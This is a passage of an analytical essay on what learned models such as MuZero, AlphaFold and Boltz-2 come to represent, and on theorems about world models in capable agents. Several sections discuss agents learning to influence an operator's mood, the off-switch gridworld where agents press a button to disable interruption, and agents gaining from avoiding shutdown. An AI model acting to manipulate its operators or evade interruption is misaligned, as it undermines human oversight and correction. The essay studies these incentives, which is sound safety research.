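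MuZero's learned policy normally steers the search towards actions to which it gives high probability. When He and colleagues removed this guidance, planning with the learned model failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout, and did much worse in Cart Pole than planning with the true rules. They conclude that the policy both saves time and keeps the search where the model is accurate. The test was harsher than normal use because, to isolate the model's contribution, they had also replaced MuZero's value estimates with random play inside the model. The result still suggests that the model is reliable mainly about things the agent has often done.

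*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) examined the latent states directly, using MountainCar, in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. Position and velocity fully describe the car's situation. MuZero was not trained to recover either, but a plot of its latent states showed that it had largely done so, with the space stretched and bent so that states of similar value lay close together. One would expect this from value equivalence, because both position and velocity affect how soon the car gets out. However, the states that g predicted drifted away from the ones that h produced for the same moments. The loss does not require the two to agree, so the model can end up representing the same situation in two different ways.

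Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control*, study a standard control engineering problem with linear dynamics, random noise and quadratic costs. They prove that a method close to MuZero's, which learns its latent model by predicting costs, finds a near-optimal controller from a finite amount of data. They assume, among other things, that every part of the hidden state eventually affects the costs, so the theorem gives no reason to expect a cost-predicting model to recover anything that never affects them.

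Results from more complex games are less clear. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024) trained MuZero on five games together with a decoder, a network that turns latent states back into images. In Go on a small board and in Gomoku (five in a row), the decoded positions stayed mostly accurate for several imagined steps. In the Atari games, the ball in Breakout disappeared, the ghosts in Ms. Pacman smeared, and the score displays blurred as imagined play went on.

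The decoder's error was part of the training, so a clear picture doesn't show that an ordinary MuZero would keep the same detail. A missing ball doesn't show that the model no longer represents the ball either, since a few wrong pixels add little to the error. But when Guei and colleagues gave the decoder less weight in Breakout, the pictures were mostly wrong and the scores showed no clear trend, which suggests that MuZero doesn't need most of what is on the screen.

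The search also makes up for some of the model's errors by averaging many estimates. In the board games, overestimates and underestimates partly cancelled. More search kept improving play in Go and Gomoku, but in Breakout and Ms. Pacman performance fell once the search used thousands of simulations. In Gomoku, the value estimates remained accurate for about ten imagined steps after the game had ended. MuZero had learned from its records that a finished game stays won or lost, although nobody had programmed its search to stop when a game ended. If the records included interruptions by an operator, MuZero could learn what follows from them in the same way.

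### An impatient operator

Suppose a system like MuZero plays a game that earns 0.8 on average when finished. Half the time, the operator is patient and lets every game finish. The rest of the time, the operator is impatient and stops half the games at random, regardless of what the agent is doing. A stopped game scores 0. Whether it is useful for the model to represent the operator's mood depends on how the engineers treat the stopped games and on what the agent can do about them.

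| Average score | Patient operator | Impatient operator | Both moods together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training leaves out stopped games | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Stopped games count as 0 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Stopped games count, and the agent always pays 0.1 to make an impatient operator patient | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If training leaves out the stopped games, every position has the same value in both moods. The mood is then like the part y in the theorem on proper value equivalence, so the model can drop it without loss.

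If the stopped games count, a model without the mood predicts 0.6 when the true value is 0.8 or 0.4. It is no longer value-equivalent to the environment, but it still picks the same moves, because an impatient operator halves the value of every move. Moves worth 0.8 and 0.7 become worth 0.4 and 0.35, so the first is still better. Training would nevertheless favour a state for the mood if the input contained some sign of it, such as the time of day. Predicting 0.6 is off by 0.2 in either mood, so telling the moods apart would remove an average squared error of 0.04. The model could therefore come to represent the operator's mood before that information was useful for choosing a move.

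This depends on the operator's stops being independent of the agent's moves. Suppose that a slow line of play earns 0.8 and a quick one 0.7 if the game finishes, that a stopped game earns nothing, and that an impatient operator stops half of the slow games but only a tenth of the quick ones. The slow line is better with a patient operator (0.8 to 0.7), but the quick line is better with an impatient one (0.63 to 0.4). The agent then benefits from knowing the operator's mood, even though it can't change it.

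Finally, suppose that the agent can show a progress bar, which makes an impatient operator patient but takes 0.1 off the reward. Overall, showing the bar raises the average reward from 0.4 to 0.7 with an impatient operator and lowers it from 0.8 to 0.7 with a patient one. A model with no state for the mood can still learn that showing the bar earns 0.7 on average and leaving it out earns 0.6, so the agent would show it in every game, which is *exploiting*. An agent whose model represents the mood would show the bar only to impatient operators and average 0.75, a gain of 0.05 a game.

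The advantage depends on how common impatient operators are. If a share q of games has an impatient operator, an agent that ignores the operator's mood earns 0.8 − 0.4q without the bar, so always showing the bar increases its reward only if q is above a quarter. An agent that represents the mood gains from the bar whenever it meets an impatient operator, however rare they are.

Training can lead the model to represent something like the operator's mood only if the mood varies, affects a reward counted in training, and leaves some sign in the input. If every operator were impatient, the model could simply learn lower values without a separate state for mood. To gain by changing the mood, the agent must be able to influence it through its actions, which matches the chain of causes that Everitt and colleagues require. The agent must also have tried the relevant action often enough to learn its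 effect, because MuZero's model is unreliable about unfamiliar actions.

Even when all of this holds, the model may represent very little about the operator. In the example, it needs only one latent distinction, between days when games get cut short and days when they don't, and the same distinction would work if the cause were a faulty power supply. The model doesn't need to represent what the operator wants or what else might placate them, unless those differences also affect the score.

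### How training treats interruptions

The procedure that Schrittwieser and colleagues describe seems close to leaving stopped games out. The training program receives board games when they finish, so a game that an engineer stopped halfway would apparently never reach it. It receives Atari games in stretches of 200 moves, so a stopped game could still contribute some stretches. But the value target for such a stretch ends with the search's estimate of the reward that would have followed, not with zero, so the interruption itself would not lower the target.

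If the software recorded an operator's interruption as the end of the game, training would treat the stopped game as a state that never changes and brings no further reward, so the interruption would count as lost reward. The label used in the code can therefore determine whether the operator's behaviour affects the values that the model learns. Time limits raise the same issue, because the program has to record a game that reaches its limit (108,000 frames in Atari) as either finished or cut off.

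Researchers lose little by leaving out a run when a simulator can produce another. Rawat (2026) observes in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* that reinforcement learning researchers traditionally own the process that generates their data and can easily produce millions of runs. Engineers working with records from a factory or a shop can't replace a lost run as easily, so they have more reason to keep interrupted ones.

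Leaving out the stopped games does not always remove the operator's influence either. If an impatient operator mostly stops games that are going badly, the remaining games will have better results than average, and the operator's mood will again help to predict the score. An agent could even gain by getting its losing games stopped. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) warn in *AI Safety Gridworlds* that counting only uninterrupted runs can introduce a bias when this count is used as the training objective, and can fail if the agent knows in advance whether it will be interrupted.

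Their off-switch environment resembles the progress-bar example. An agent crosses a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses one point per step. On the way it must pass a square that, half the time, holds it in place until the run ends after 100 steps. A button off the direct path disables this interruption. Interrupted runs count towards the reward, so pressing the button raises the agent's average reward. If the direct path took ten steps, this would be true even if the detour added nearly 70. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts only uninterrupted runs and so gives no credit for avoiding interruptions. In tests on this and other environments where the hidden score differs from the reward, two standard learning agents learned to collect the reward quite well but did poorly on the hidden scores.

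Another approach is to override the agent's actions during an interruption instead of freezing it. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates the standard Orseau and Armstrong proposed for this, which is that the agent should still learn a policy that would be optimal if no interruption ever happened again. Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action assuming the best actions will follow, meets the standard if it explores enough. Methods that learn the value of the actions they actually take may fail it, because those actions include the overrides. MuZero's value targets contain rewards that actually followed, so an override that lowered those rewards would probably lower its value estimates too. Leike and colleagues also mention a proposal to let an interrupted run continue in simulation, which would keep the interruption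 out of the agent's experience.

### Video compression

MuZero has also been used outside games. *MuZero with Self-competition for Rate Control in VP9 Video Compression* (Mandhane, Zhernov and colleagues, 2022) applied it to an open-source program that compresses online video. For each frame, the agent picks a whole number from 0 to 255 that sets how coarsely the program encodes it. A lower number gives a better picture but uses more data. The agent tries to get the best picture quality while keeping the video within a size target, so it has to save data on still scenes for busy ones later. On 3,062 five-second clips, its files were on average 6.28% smaller than those from the program's usual method at the same quality.

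The agent's input contains statistics about the video, the quality and size of the frames encoded so far, the position and type of the next frame, and the size target. The target is the input most closely connected to a person, because a user sets it. It varies during training and affects the reward, so representing it should help the model predict reward, but the agent's encoding choices cannot change it. Viewers, the company's costs and the engineers who might stop the job appear in neither the input nor the reward. The conditions for an incentive to influence people were therefore not met. The team also trained the network to predict several measures of the encoding itself, so the model contains some things that value prediction alone would not require.

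The standard used to score the agent comes closer to meeting the conditions. For each pair of a video and a size target, the training program keeps a running average of the agent's earlier results. A run earns +1 if it beats that average and −1 if it falls short. The program first compares how far each exceeds the size target, and compares picture quality only if both the run and the average are within it. The average varies, affects the reward, and changes with the agent's choices. An agent that encoded a video badly would face an easier standard the next time that video came up.

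Mandhane and colleagues do not report such behaviour, and the training gives no reason to expect it. The reward for each run depends on the average before that run, so a lower standard would help only in later runs. The value target stops at the end of the clip and therefore excludes those runs. If engineers instead trained the agent on its total reward over many runs, and its input contained some information about the current standard, a model that represented the agent's past results would predict that total better.

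## What proofs say a capable agent must model

MuZero trains for a single score, so its model can leave out anything that doesn't affect that score. An agent that has to achieve many goals in the same environment can leave out much less. Researchers have tried to prove how much such an agent must know, whatever its design or training. Their theorems help separate what a capable agent needs from what one training method produces.

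### The general-agents theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability, written p below. There are at least two actions, and the agent can eventually get from any state to any other. The agent is a policy that takes a goal and the history so far as input, and it never chooses at random.

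The simplest goals are to reach a certain state, or take a certain action there, either now, at the next step or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, and a goal can join several sequences with "or", so that completing any one of them is enough. The *depth* n of a goal is the length of its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a robot cleaner must clean the kitchen and the living room in either order and then return to its charger, which is a goal of depth 3.

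The agent doesn't have to be perfect. It has a *failure rate* δ if, for every goal up to depth n,

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it).

With δ = 0.1, an agent must achieve a goal at least 54% of the time if the best possible agent would achieve it 60% of the time. The theorem is that anyone who can ask what such an agent would do under different goals can work out an estimate p̂ of each transition probability, with an error of at most

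|p̂ − p| ≤ √[ 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

The bound on the model's error shrinks as the agent becomes more reliable or handles deeper goals. Even an agent with a failure rate close to 1 must have an accurate model if it keeps to that rate on deep enough goals.

### How a choice reveals a probability

The proof uses either-or goals. Suppose that a cleaner can push a sticky door, which opens 30% of the time and then swings shut. Its goal is to do one of two things:

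- beep, then push the door 25 times, with at most k of the pushes opening it;
- flash its light, then push the door 25 times, with more than k of the pushes opening it.

The first action commits the cleaner to one option. The cleaner can't influence how many pushes succeed, so it should pick the more likely outcome. At k = 6, the chance of at most six openings is 34%, so it should flash. At k = 7, the chance of at most seven is 51%, so it should beep. The switch at 7 gives an estimate of 7/25, or 0.28. A cleaner with δ = 0.1 could still flash at k = 7, because 49% is more than nine tenths of 51%, but it would have to beep at k = 8. Its choices give an estimate of either 0.28 or 0.32.

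Each push adds two steps to the goal (getting to the door and pushing it, then seeing the result), and the opening signal adds one, so a goal with 25 pushes has depth 51. The theorem assumes an agent that can handle every goal up to depth n, but the proof uses only a small set of either-or goals like these and requires no access to the agent's internals.

### Rare events

For n = 51 and δ = 0.1, the denominator in the bound is 45. An agent must know a transition probability of 0.5 to within about 0.105. For a probability of 0.01, the bound is about 0.021, roughly twice the probability. An estimate of zero falls within that bound, so the agent may miss the transition altogether. At these settings, the bound rules out an estimate of zero only for probabilities above about 4.3%.

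An operator's intervention could easily be this rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance, each time the cleaner enters the study, that its owner carries it back to the dock. Over 25 visits, the chance of no intervention is 78%. A perfect agent would therefore bet on none, and so would an agent whose model ruled interventions out, so we can't distinguish the two by their bets. With δ = 0.1, an agent has to bet on at least one intervention only when the goal involves 75 visits or more, a depth of at least 151. An agent that works on long tasks therefore needs to model rare interventions more accurately than one that works on short tasks.

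But agents may not stay reliable at such depths. Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *World Models in Pieces* that an imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state can't keep the same failure rate at every depth. For example, an agent that is 99% as likely as the best agent to succeed at a step will be only about half as likely to succeed at repeating it 70 times.

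They therefore assess an agent one transition at a time. If it does well on goals that depend on a particular transition, it must be accurate about that transition, even if it is wrong about much else. They tested this on an agent with limited experience of a 625-state maze. The agent took near-optimal routes when they placed a key and a door at transitions that had passed the test, but it often got stuck in loops when they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed.

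By the same reasoning, a cleaner whose goals never depend on its owner can be wrong about the owner and still do well. The test also requires the examiner to have the true probability, or a good estimate of it, beforehand. For example, to check whether an agent models its operators accurately, an examiner would first need reliable figures on how often they intervene.

### A test in a random environment

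Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their questioning procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behaviour, with ten agents for each amount. With goals up to depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. Raising the maximum depth to 600 barely reduced these errors, to 0.155 and 0.031, which suggests that most of the remaining error was in what the agents had learned. At every level of training, the agents did as badly as possible on some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition, but the procedure still worked well on average.

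These agents were designed to have world models. Each one estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and planned with those estimates. The questioning procedure used only the agents' choices, so the experiment shows that it can recover a model that already exists. Only the proof supports the claim that an agent built without an explicit model must acquire the same information.

### Agents with only immediate goals

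Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of a *myopic* agent, even a perfect one, put no limits on any transition probability. A myopic agent's goals must all be achieved at the next step, so it needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. Suppose that two buttons open a door equally often. Always pressing the left one is then perfect behaviour, whether the door opens 1% or 99% of the time. An observer who sees only the agent's choices can never rule out that all its available actions were equally likely to succeed.

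An agent with only immediate goals doesn't need a world model, but it may still have one, as a language model does even when it answers one question at a time.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem takes the set of states as given. Suppose the designers describe the cleaner only by its position and battery charge. The owner's interventions then appear as a small chance of jumping from the study to the dock. A capable enough agent has to know about the jump, but it doesn't need a state for the owner, so this is *exploiting* in the sense used earlier. If the owner's habits change from week to week, the probabilities change too, and the theorem no longer applies.

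The result therefore gives no reason to expect an agent's ontology to widen. It concerns how accurately an agent must know a domain that someone has already defined. If the goals include cleaning the study while the owner is out, the agent must predict the owner's movements, but only because whoever wrote the goals included the owner in the state space.

A permanent shutdown breaks the assumption that every state can lead to every other. The proof requires that the agent can come back and try the same transition again, which it can't do once it has been scrapped. A temporary stop fits the assumption as long as someone eventually restarts the machine. An agent with long-term goals would probably also need to know which actions risk ending its operation for good, but this theorem doesn't prove that.

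The theorem also doesn't show that an agent uses its model. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the information is present in the policy. An enormous table that lists a good action for every goal and every history would meet the theorem's conditions, and an outsider could extract a world model from it, but the table doesn't predict or plan. Whether an agent can work out for itself that avoiding shutdown would be useful depends on how it chooses its actions, which the theorem leaves out by design.

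### Randomness and hidden states

The original proof covers only agents that never randomise and always see the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both restrictions. For agents that randomise, the failure rate δ must be below one half, because an agent that chooses between the two options of an either-or goal by tossing a coin succeeds at least half as often as the best agent without knowing anything about the environment. The guarantee is also weaker. With 25 trials and δ = 0.1, the error bound rises from about 0.105 to 0.19 for a transition of probability 0.5, and from 0.021 to about 0.09 for one of probability 0.01.

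Cifuentes also shows that simpler goals are enough for agents that don't randomise. In the door example, the agent could choose between the goal that the next r pushes all succeed and the goal that the next s pushes all fail. The examiner varies r and s to find where the agent switches from one goal to the other.

The result for hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. The cleaner needs knowledge only for its first choice, whether to beep or flash. After that it can move at random, because with no time limit it will eventually push the door often enough. Cifuentes notes that penalising slowness might make the result false.

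The result also requires goals that refer to the true states, including states the agent can't recognise. If goals refer only to observations, an agent that always observes the same thing can perform perfectly while knowing nothing about the underlying world. Many real systems are closer to the second case, because their rewards come from recorded signals. A robot cleaner whose goals concern only its bump sensor needs to distinguish its owner from a chair only if the difference affects later bumps. An agent's model therefore has to include hidden people only if its goals refer to them or to something they affect.

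### Coping with a changed environment

An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), is more relevant to widening. It concerns an agent that must keep making good decisions when something in its environment changes. In the paper's example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and causes side effects. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To judge who is most at risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects each disease and how the diseases produce symptoms.

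In the formal version, an agent makes a single decision from some observations, and a utility function scores the result. A *shift* is an outside change to one or more variables, such as fixing a variable at some value, or a random mixture of such changes. The agent knows which shift occurred. Richens and Everitt prove that if the agent decides optimally under every such shift, its decisions reveal all the direct and indirect causes of its utility, including those it never observes, as well as how these causes affect one another and with what probabilities. The proof mixes shifts in different proportions and finds the points where the agent's decision changes, much as the other proof varies k.

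The theorem has exceptions in finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects how much the utility varies but not its average. If the decisions are slightly worse than optimal, the recovered model is slightly wrong and may lack some weak causal links. Conversely, an accurate causal model is enough to work out good decisions under any of these shifts.

Coping with shifts takes more knowledge than achieving many goals in a fixed environment. Suppose the light in the study is on exactly when the owner is there. To plan, the cleaner can treat the light as a sign of the owner without knowing which causes which. If someone puts the light on a timer, the cleaner needs to know that the owner's presence used to cause the light to be on, and not the reverse.

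The causes of a system's utility can lie well outside its apparent subject. A program might forecast how many computing jobs will finish each day, using only the jobs' sizes and start times. If an engineer sometimes cancels jobs, the engineer's decisions affect the program's score. To stay accurate when given the engineer's new working hours, the program must contain information about how those hours affect cancellations. Robustness here therefore requires it to represent the engineer, or at least the engineer's effect on the jobs.

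But the theorem assumes an agent that already copes with every shift, and it doesn't show that training will produce one. A narrow program may instead make bad forecasts once the engineer's hours change. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent can't learn a causal model from training data that leave the causes undetermined. They also fix the list of variables in advance, so the shifts don't include the appearance of an entirely new kind of thing.

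Richens and Everitt's proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment. The forecasting program can predict the engineer, but its forecasts don't change what the engineer does. It could have an incentive to influence the engineer only if they did. Richens and Everitt expect the theorem can be extended to decisions that affect the environment, because the restriction mainly simplifies the proof.

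### The good regulator theorem

People often cite a much older result for the claim that controlling something requires a model of it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, study a regulator whose actions R combine with the state S of a system to produce an outcome Z. They call regulation successful if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible:

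H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. The theorem is that the simplest of the most successful regulators always takes the same action in a given state. If a regulator sometimes chose at random between two actions with different outcomes, shifting the probabilities towards one of them could lower the entropy. Choosing at random between actions with the same outcome has no benefit, so the simplest regulator doesn't do it. Conant and Ashby call the resulting rule for which action to take in each state a model of the system.

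That is a very weak sense of "model". Richens and colleagues object that the rule may assign the same action to every state. Suppose a regulator always leaves the drain of a rainwater tank open. The tank is always empty, so the entropy is zero and the regulation counts as perfect, even if the owner wanted water. This rule also counts as a model, although it contains no information about the weather and predicts nothing.

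Conant and Ashby's conclusion is also narrower than their title suggests. They allow that regulators that aren't models may be equally successful, and say only that these are needlessly complex. In *A “Good Regulator Theorem” for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks with no apparent model, which suggests that the theorem doesn't easily extend beyond its original setting.

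## AlphaFold and its successors: how far molecular data reaches

DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure from a description of the molecule. It does not pursue goals, unlike the agents in the theorems of Richens and colleagues. But it learned from decades of laboratory work in which people chose what to measure and how. It is therefore a good case for asking what accurate prediction alone leads a network to represent, and whether that includes anything about the people who produced the data.

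### From sequence to structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2 takes in the order of the amino acids and a *multiple sequence alignment*, a table in which each row is a related protein and matching positions share a column. The alignment holds clues about shape because positions that touch tend to evolve together. If one mutation makes an amino acid bulkier, a second that makes its neighbour smaller may restore the fit, so the two columns change together. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (Lee and Porter, 2026) reports that about 98% of the pairs of positions that evolve together are close in space.

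As Mehta (2026) describes in *Neural spectroscopy of AlphaFold2 reveals encoded protein conformational landscapes*, the core of the network, called the Evoformer, has 48 blocks. Each block updates two internal tables, one about the aligned proteins and one about every pair of positions in the chain. A final module turns the result into coordinates. The program then feeds the predicted structure back into the network, and three repeats are usually enough. It also gives confidence scores for each position and for the overall arrangement. The training data were experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, and some structures that the network itself had predicted.

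None of this is planning, because the repeats refine one answer and don't compare courses of action. The choice of which chain to submit is the nearest thing to an action, and a person makes it. King (2026) points out in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* that people also define a predictive model's problem and choose its input and output formats, training data and measure of success. A broad agent can call AlphaFold as a tool, as it can call a chess engine, but AlphaFold remains a predictor.

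### Weakening the network

Proteins move, and many have several shapes, some of them rare. AlphaFold 2 normally gives one. Mehta tested whether its parameters hold information about the others by altering them and watching how the predictions changed. Each table of weights W in the first d blocks became

W′ = λ G_σ(W),

where G_σ blends each weight slightly with its neighbours and λ shrinks the result. In the main experiments λ was 0.75, and more than 99% of the change came from the shrinking. Mehta also used a much smaller alignment than normal, because larger ones suppressed the effect.

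The main test protein was ubiquitin, which has 76 amino acids. Weakening the first three blocks made the prediction fail, for reasons that remain unclear, but weakening four to 20 blocks barely changed it. Beyond about 22 blocks, the predicted structure broke down in a consistent order. Mehta sorted its contacts into three groups and found 84 settings that broke all three groups, but not all at once. In all 84, the group ranked least stable in experiments broke first. The most stable group broke last in 67 settings and tied for last in the other 17.

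The altered predictions covered 72.6% of the region that long physical simulations had visited on a plot of two measures of how folded the protein is. Random noise of the same total size did not have this effect, and it broke the chain itself in 80% of runs, compared with 18% for the shrinking.

This is fair evidence that the weights encode how firmly different parts of ubiquitin hold together, but weaker evidence that the network has learned how proteins fold. Mehta warns that the order in which regions break is not a sequence in time. The region that breaks first is also the one whose atoms are hardest to locate in crystals, so the network could have learned from the training structures that this region is loose.

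Results for two other proteins were less encouraging. The five separately trained versions of AlphaFold 2 predicted similar structures for ubiquitin but five different ones for α-synuclein, which has no fixed shape. The bacterial clock protein KaiB has two folds, and AlphaFold 2 predicts one of them. Shrinking the network's weights unravelled that fold without producing the other. Only 31 of 71,775 structures passed the usual threshold for resembling the second fold, and Mehta judged that none of them had it. However, Lee and Porter report that other AlphaFold-based methods can predict both folds. The network may therefore be able to predict a shape even if shrinking its weights doesn't produce it.

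### Proteins with two folds

KaiB is a *fold-switching* protein, meaning that it rearranges its local structure and changes its function in response to its surroundings. Perhaps 4–5% of proteins do this. They make a useful test because a network that had learned the physics of folding should find both folds, while one that relies on memorized structures should find mainly those in its training data.

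Lee and Porter describe a benchmark in which their group sampled about 300,000 structures, using several versions of AlphaFold and methods that alter the alignment to produce other shapes. The predictions succeeded for 35% of the 92 proteins whose two folds were probably both in the training data, and for one of the seven proteins with a fold outside it. That difference is weak evidence by itself, because if the true rate were still 35%, seven attempts would yield at most one success about 23% of the time.

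Individual proteins provide better evidence. One end of the bacterial protein RfaH changes from a bundle of helices to a sheet when RfaH binds to certain partners. *Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* (Chakravarty, Lee and Porter, 2024) reports that AlphaFold 2 predicts the helices, which were probably in its training data, even though RfaH's sequence alignment strongly supports the sheet. CFold, a network of the same design that Bryant and Noé trained without alternative folds, predicts the sheet from the same alignment. AlphaFold 2 therefore seems to have relied more on a memorized structure than on the evidence in its input.

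AlphaFold makes a similar error with the human protein BCCIP. The protein has two forms whose sequences are about 80% identical but whose structures are very different. AlphaFold 2 and its successor, AlphaFold 3, predict the same structure for both. The true structure of the second form became public only in 2023, too late for either training set.

Wayment-Steele and colleagues argue instead that AlphaFold 2 uses signs that positions in a protein evolved together. They sorted the related sequences of RfaH and of another fold switcher, Mad2, into 345 clusters and gave AlphaFold 2 one cluster at a time. Twelve clusters produced a correct fold at least half the time, but did so less often after the researchers shuffled the alignment columns, which should destroy those signs. Lee and Porter gave the same 12 clusters to CFold, which had not been trained on the alternative folds, and none of its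 1,200 predictions matched experiment.

These results are compatible because the signs in a cluster may help AlphaFold 2 select a fold it memorized in training without being enough for it to work out a new one. CFold also learned from less data, so its failures don't show exactly what AlphaFold 2 can infer. It still predicted 57% of the alternative shapes that its designers had kept out of training, mostly those that needed small or moderate changes. The design can therefore predict shapes it wasn't trained on, but apparently not a different fold.

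### Adding other molecules

AlphaFold 3 predicts the joint structure of proteins with DNA, RNA, small molecules and ions. Researchers call such programs *co-folding models* because they predict a protein and whatever binds to it as a single structure, instead of predicting each separately and then fitting them together.

This counts as widening if the original domain was proteins, but if it was molecular structure, the ontology has only grown within it. In either case, engineers made the change. AlphaFold 2 had no input for a drug molecule or a strand of DNA, so training it for longer on proteins would not have given it a way to represent either. The demand presumably came from biology and medicine. Proteins carry out many of their functions by binding to other molecules, which can change the protein's shape, as with RfaH, and drug designers need to know where a candidate drug will bind.

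The larger ontology lets Boltz-2, another co-folding model, place a compound differently depending on which other molecules are present. *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?* (Hasyim, 2026) tests it on an enzyme with two pockets. When Boltz-2 receives the enzyme and one compound, it puts the compound in the main pocket 99.97% of the time. When a second drug is present to fill that pocket, it puts the first compound in the other pocket 99.99% of the time. A model with no states for small molecules could not make this distinction. However, both arrangements were in the training data, so the result doesn't show that Boltz-2 derived them from physics.

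### Learned physics and the pull of known structures

Boltz-2 starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a structure remains. Running it many times shows which structures are common, but one with a probability of one in a million would take about a million runs to find. Hasyim instead made small changes to the noise behind a finished structure, reran the later steps, and used a bias to favour rare shapes. Correcting for the bias afterwards gives the probability p(s) that Boltz-2 itself assigns to a shape s. The results form a landscape,

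F(s) = −ln p(s),

in which common shapes are valleys and rare ones are high ground.

The best sign of learned physics came from EF-Tu, a protein that helps bacteria build other proteins. The training data included its closed and open forms, but Boltz-2 also produced a half-open form that wasn't in the data. Hasyim checked this form with two force fields, which are formulas for the energy of an arrangement of atoms. One had an energy minimum at the half-open form, but the other showed only a change in slope there, so the support is partial.

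Boltz-2's probabilities were much less accurate than its structures. In experiments, the tiny protein chignolin is unfolded about 45% of the time, but Boltz-2 gives it a 0.0025% chance of leaving its folded state. That probability implies an energy difference of about 10.6 in units of thermal energy (kT), while the experiments imply 0.2. For EF-Tu bound to the small molecule GDP, Boltz-2 almost never produced the open form, although that is the form in the crystal and one force field gave it little energy penalty. Boltz-2 tends to make one shape far too stable, and that shape isn't always the correct crystal structure.

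To measure how closely a predicted position for a small molecule copies the training data, Hasyim adapted a score called SuCOS:

SuCOS(x) = maxₖ cₖ [½Fₖ + ½(1 − Pₖ)].

For each molecule k in the training data, Fₖ measures how well its chemical features overlap with those of the predicted molecule, Pₖ is the share of the predicted molecule's volume that lies outside molecule k, and cₖ is the share of the surrounding pocket that the two have in common. A score near 1 means the prediction is nearly a copy of a training example.

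Hasyim applied the score to three complexes published after the training cutoff. In one, Boltz-2 gave the correct position a 74% chance, although that position had low similarity to the training data. In another, every position it produced was at least 20 ångströms (two billionths of a metre) from the correct one and scored several times higher on similarity. In the third, the correct position was close to a training example, so the score could not distinguish generalization from memorization. Three cases can't show how common each outcome is, but they show that the same model can favour a correct position unlike its training data and also produce wrong positions that resemble that data more closely than the correct one does.

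### Traces of the laboratory

Some of this pull probably comes from how laboratories work. Crystallography tends to capture a protein's most stable shape, and Chakravarty and colleagues cite evidence that the Protein Data Bank favours proteins that are easy to purify and study. Scientists also choose which molecules to put with a protein. For the cancer-related enzyme MEK1, Boltz-2 predicted a second position for a drug that neither experiment nor the force field supported. The error may have come from the enzyme's structures with a natural binding partner, two thirds of which have a similar chemical group in that place.

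The predictions therefore depend on laboratory practice, but this doesn't show that the model represents laboratories. This dependence is *exploiting*, the weakest of the three grades of involvement. A network trained on one shape for each protein would overpredict those shapes even if a computer had generated them all.

As with MuZero and the impatient operator, a state for laboratory conditions would be useful in training only if those conditions varied, affected the error and left some sign in the input. The first two are plausible, because a protein can look different in a crystal and in solution. Signs in the input are scarcer, since AlphaFold 2's input is mainly sequences, but some exist. Biologists often attach a short tail of the amino acid histidine to a protein to make it easier to purify, and the tail can remain in the sequence they deposit. A network could learn that chains with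 such tails tend to have well-ordered structures. That would still be exploiting if the network treated the tail as just another feature of the chain.

Better evidence would be an internal state that represented the experimental method across many unrelated proteins. Researchers could look for one with a probe, as they did for chess concepts in AlphaZero, and test it on protein families left out of the probe's training. They would have to rule out simpler explanations such as protein size, because some methods work better on small proteins. They could then shift the network's activity along the direction the probe identified. If the state represents the method, predictions for unrelated proteins should change as if the proteins had been measured in solution instead of in crystals.

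Even a clear result would fall far short of showing that the system models its operators. Most of the scientists who determined the structures don't run AlphaFold, and an internal state that represents "crystal" could be useful without any information about who grew the crystal. These networks don't reliably infer even a protein's second fold, though some writers argue that a capable system could infer much of the wider world from scientific facts.

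### Orbits without gravity

It is hard to say how much physics a protein model has learned, because nobody has a short, complete description of folding to compare it with. The question is easier to test on planetary orbits, which Newton's laws describe almost perfectly. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a network trained on simulated orbits has learned those laws.

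Their definitions differ from those used so far. A *foundation model* is a learning algorithm that takes a dataset D and returns a prediction function m̂_D. This includes a pretrained network that researchers fine-tune on D. A *world model* is a set of states Φ with a rule φ that assigns each input x to a state φ(x). It determines which situations count as the same but needn't include a rule for how they change.

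Any learner has to go beyond its examples somehow, and its *inductive bias* is its tendency to do so in some ways and not others. The *inductive bias probe* fine-tunes a model on many small artificial datasets whose answers depend only on the state. If the model has learned those states, its predictions for new inputs should depend on them too. When there are finitely many states and the answers are yes or no, two scores measure this:

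- R-IB = E[ 1{m̂_D(x) = m̂_D(x′)} | φ(x) = φ(x′) ], the chance that two inputs in the same state get the same prediction;
- D-IB = 1 − E[ 1{m̂_D(x) = m̂_D(x′)} | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) ], the chance that two inputs in different states get different predictions.

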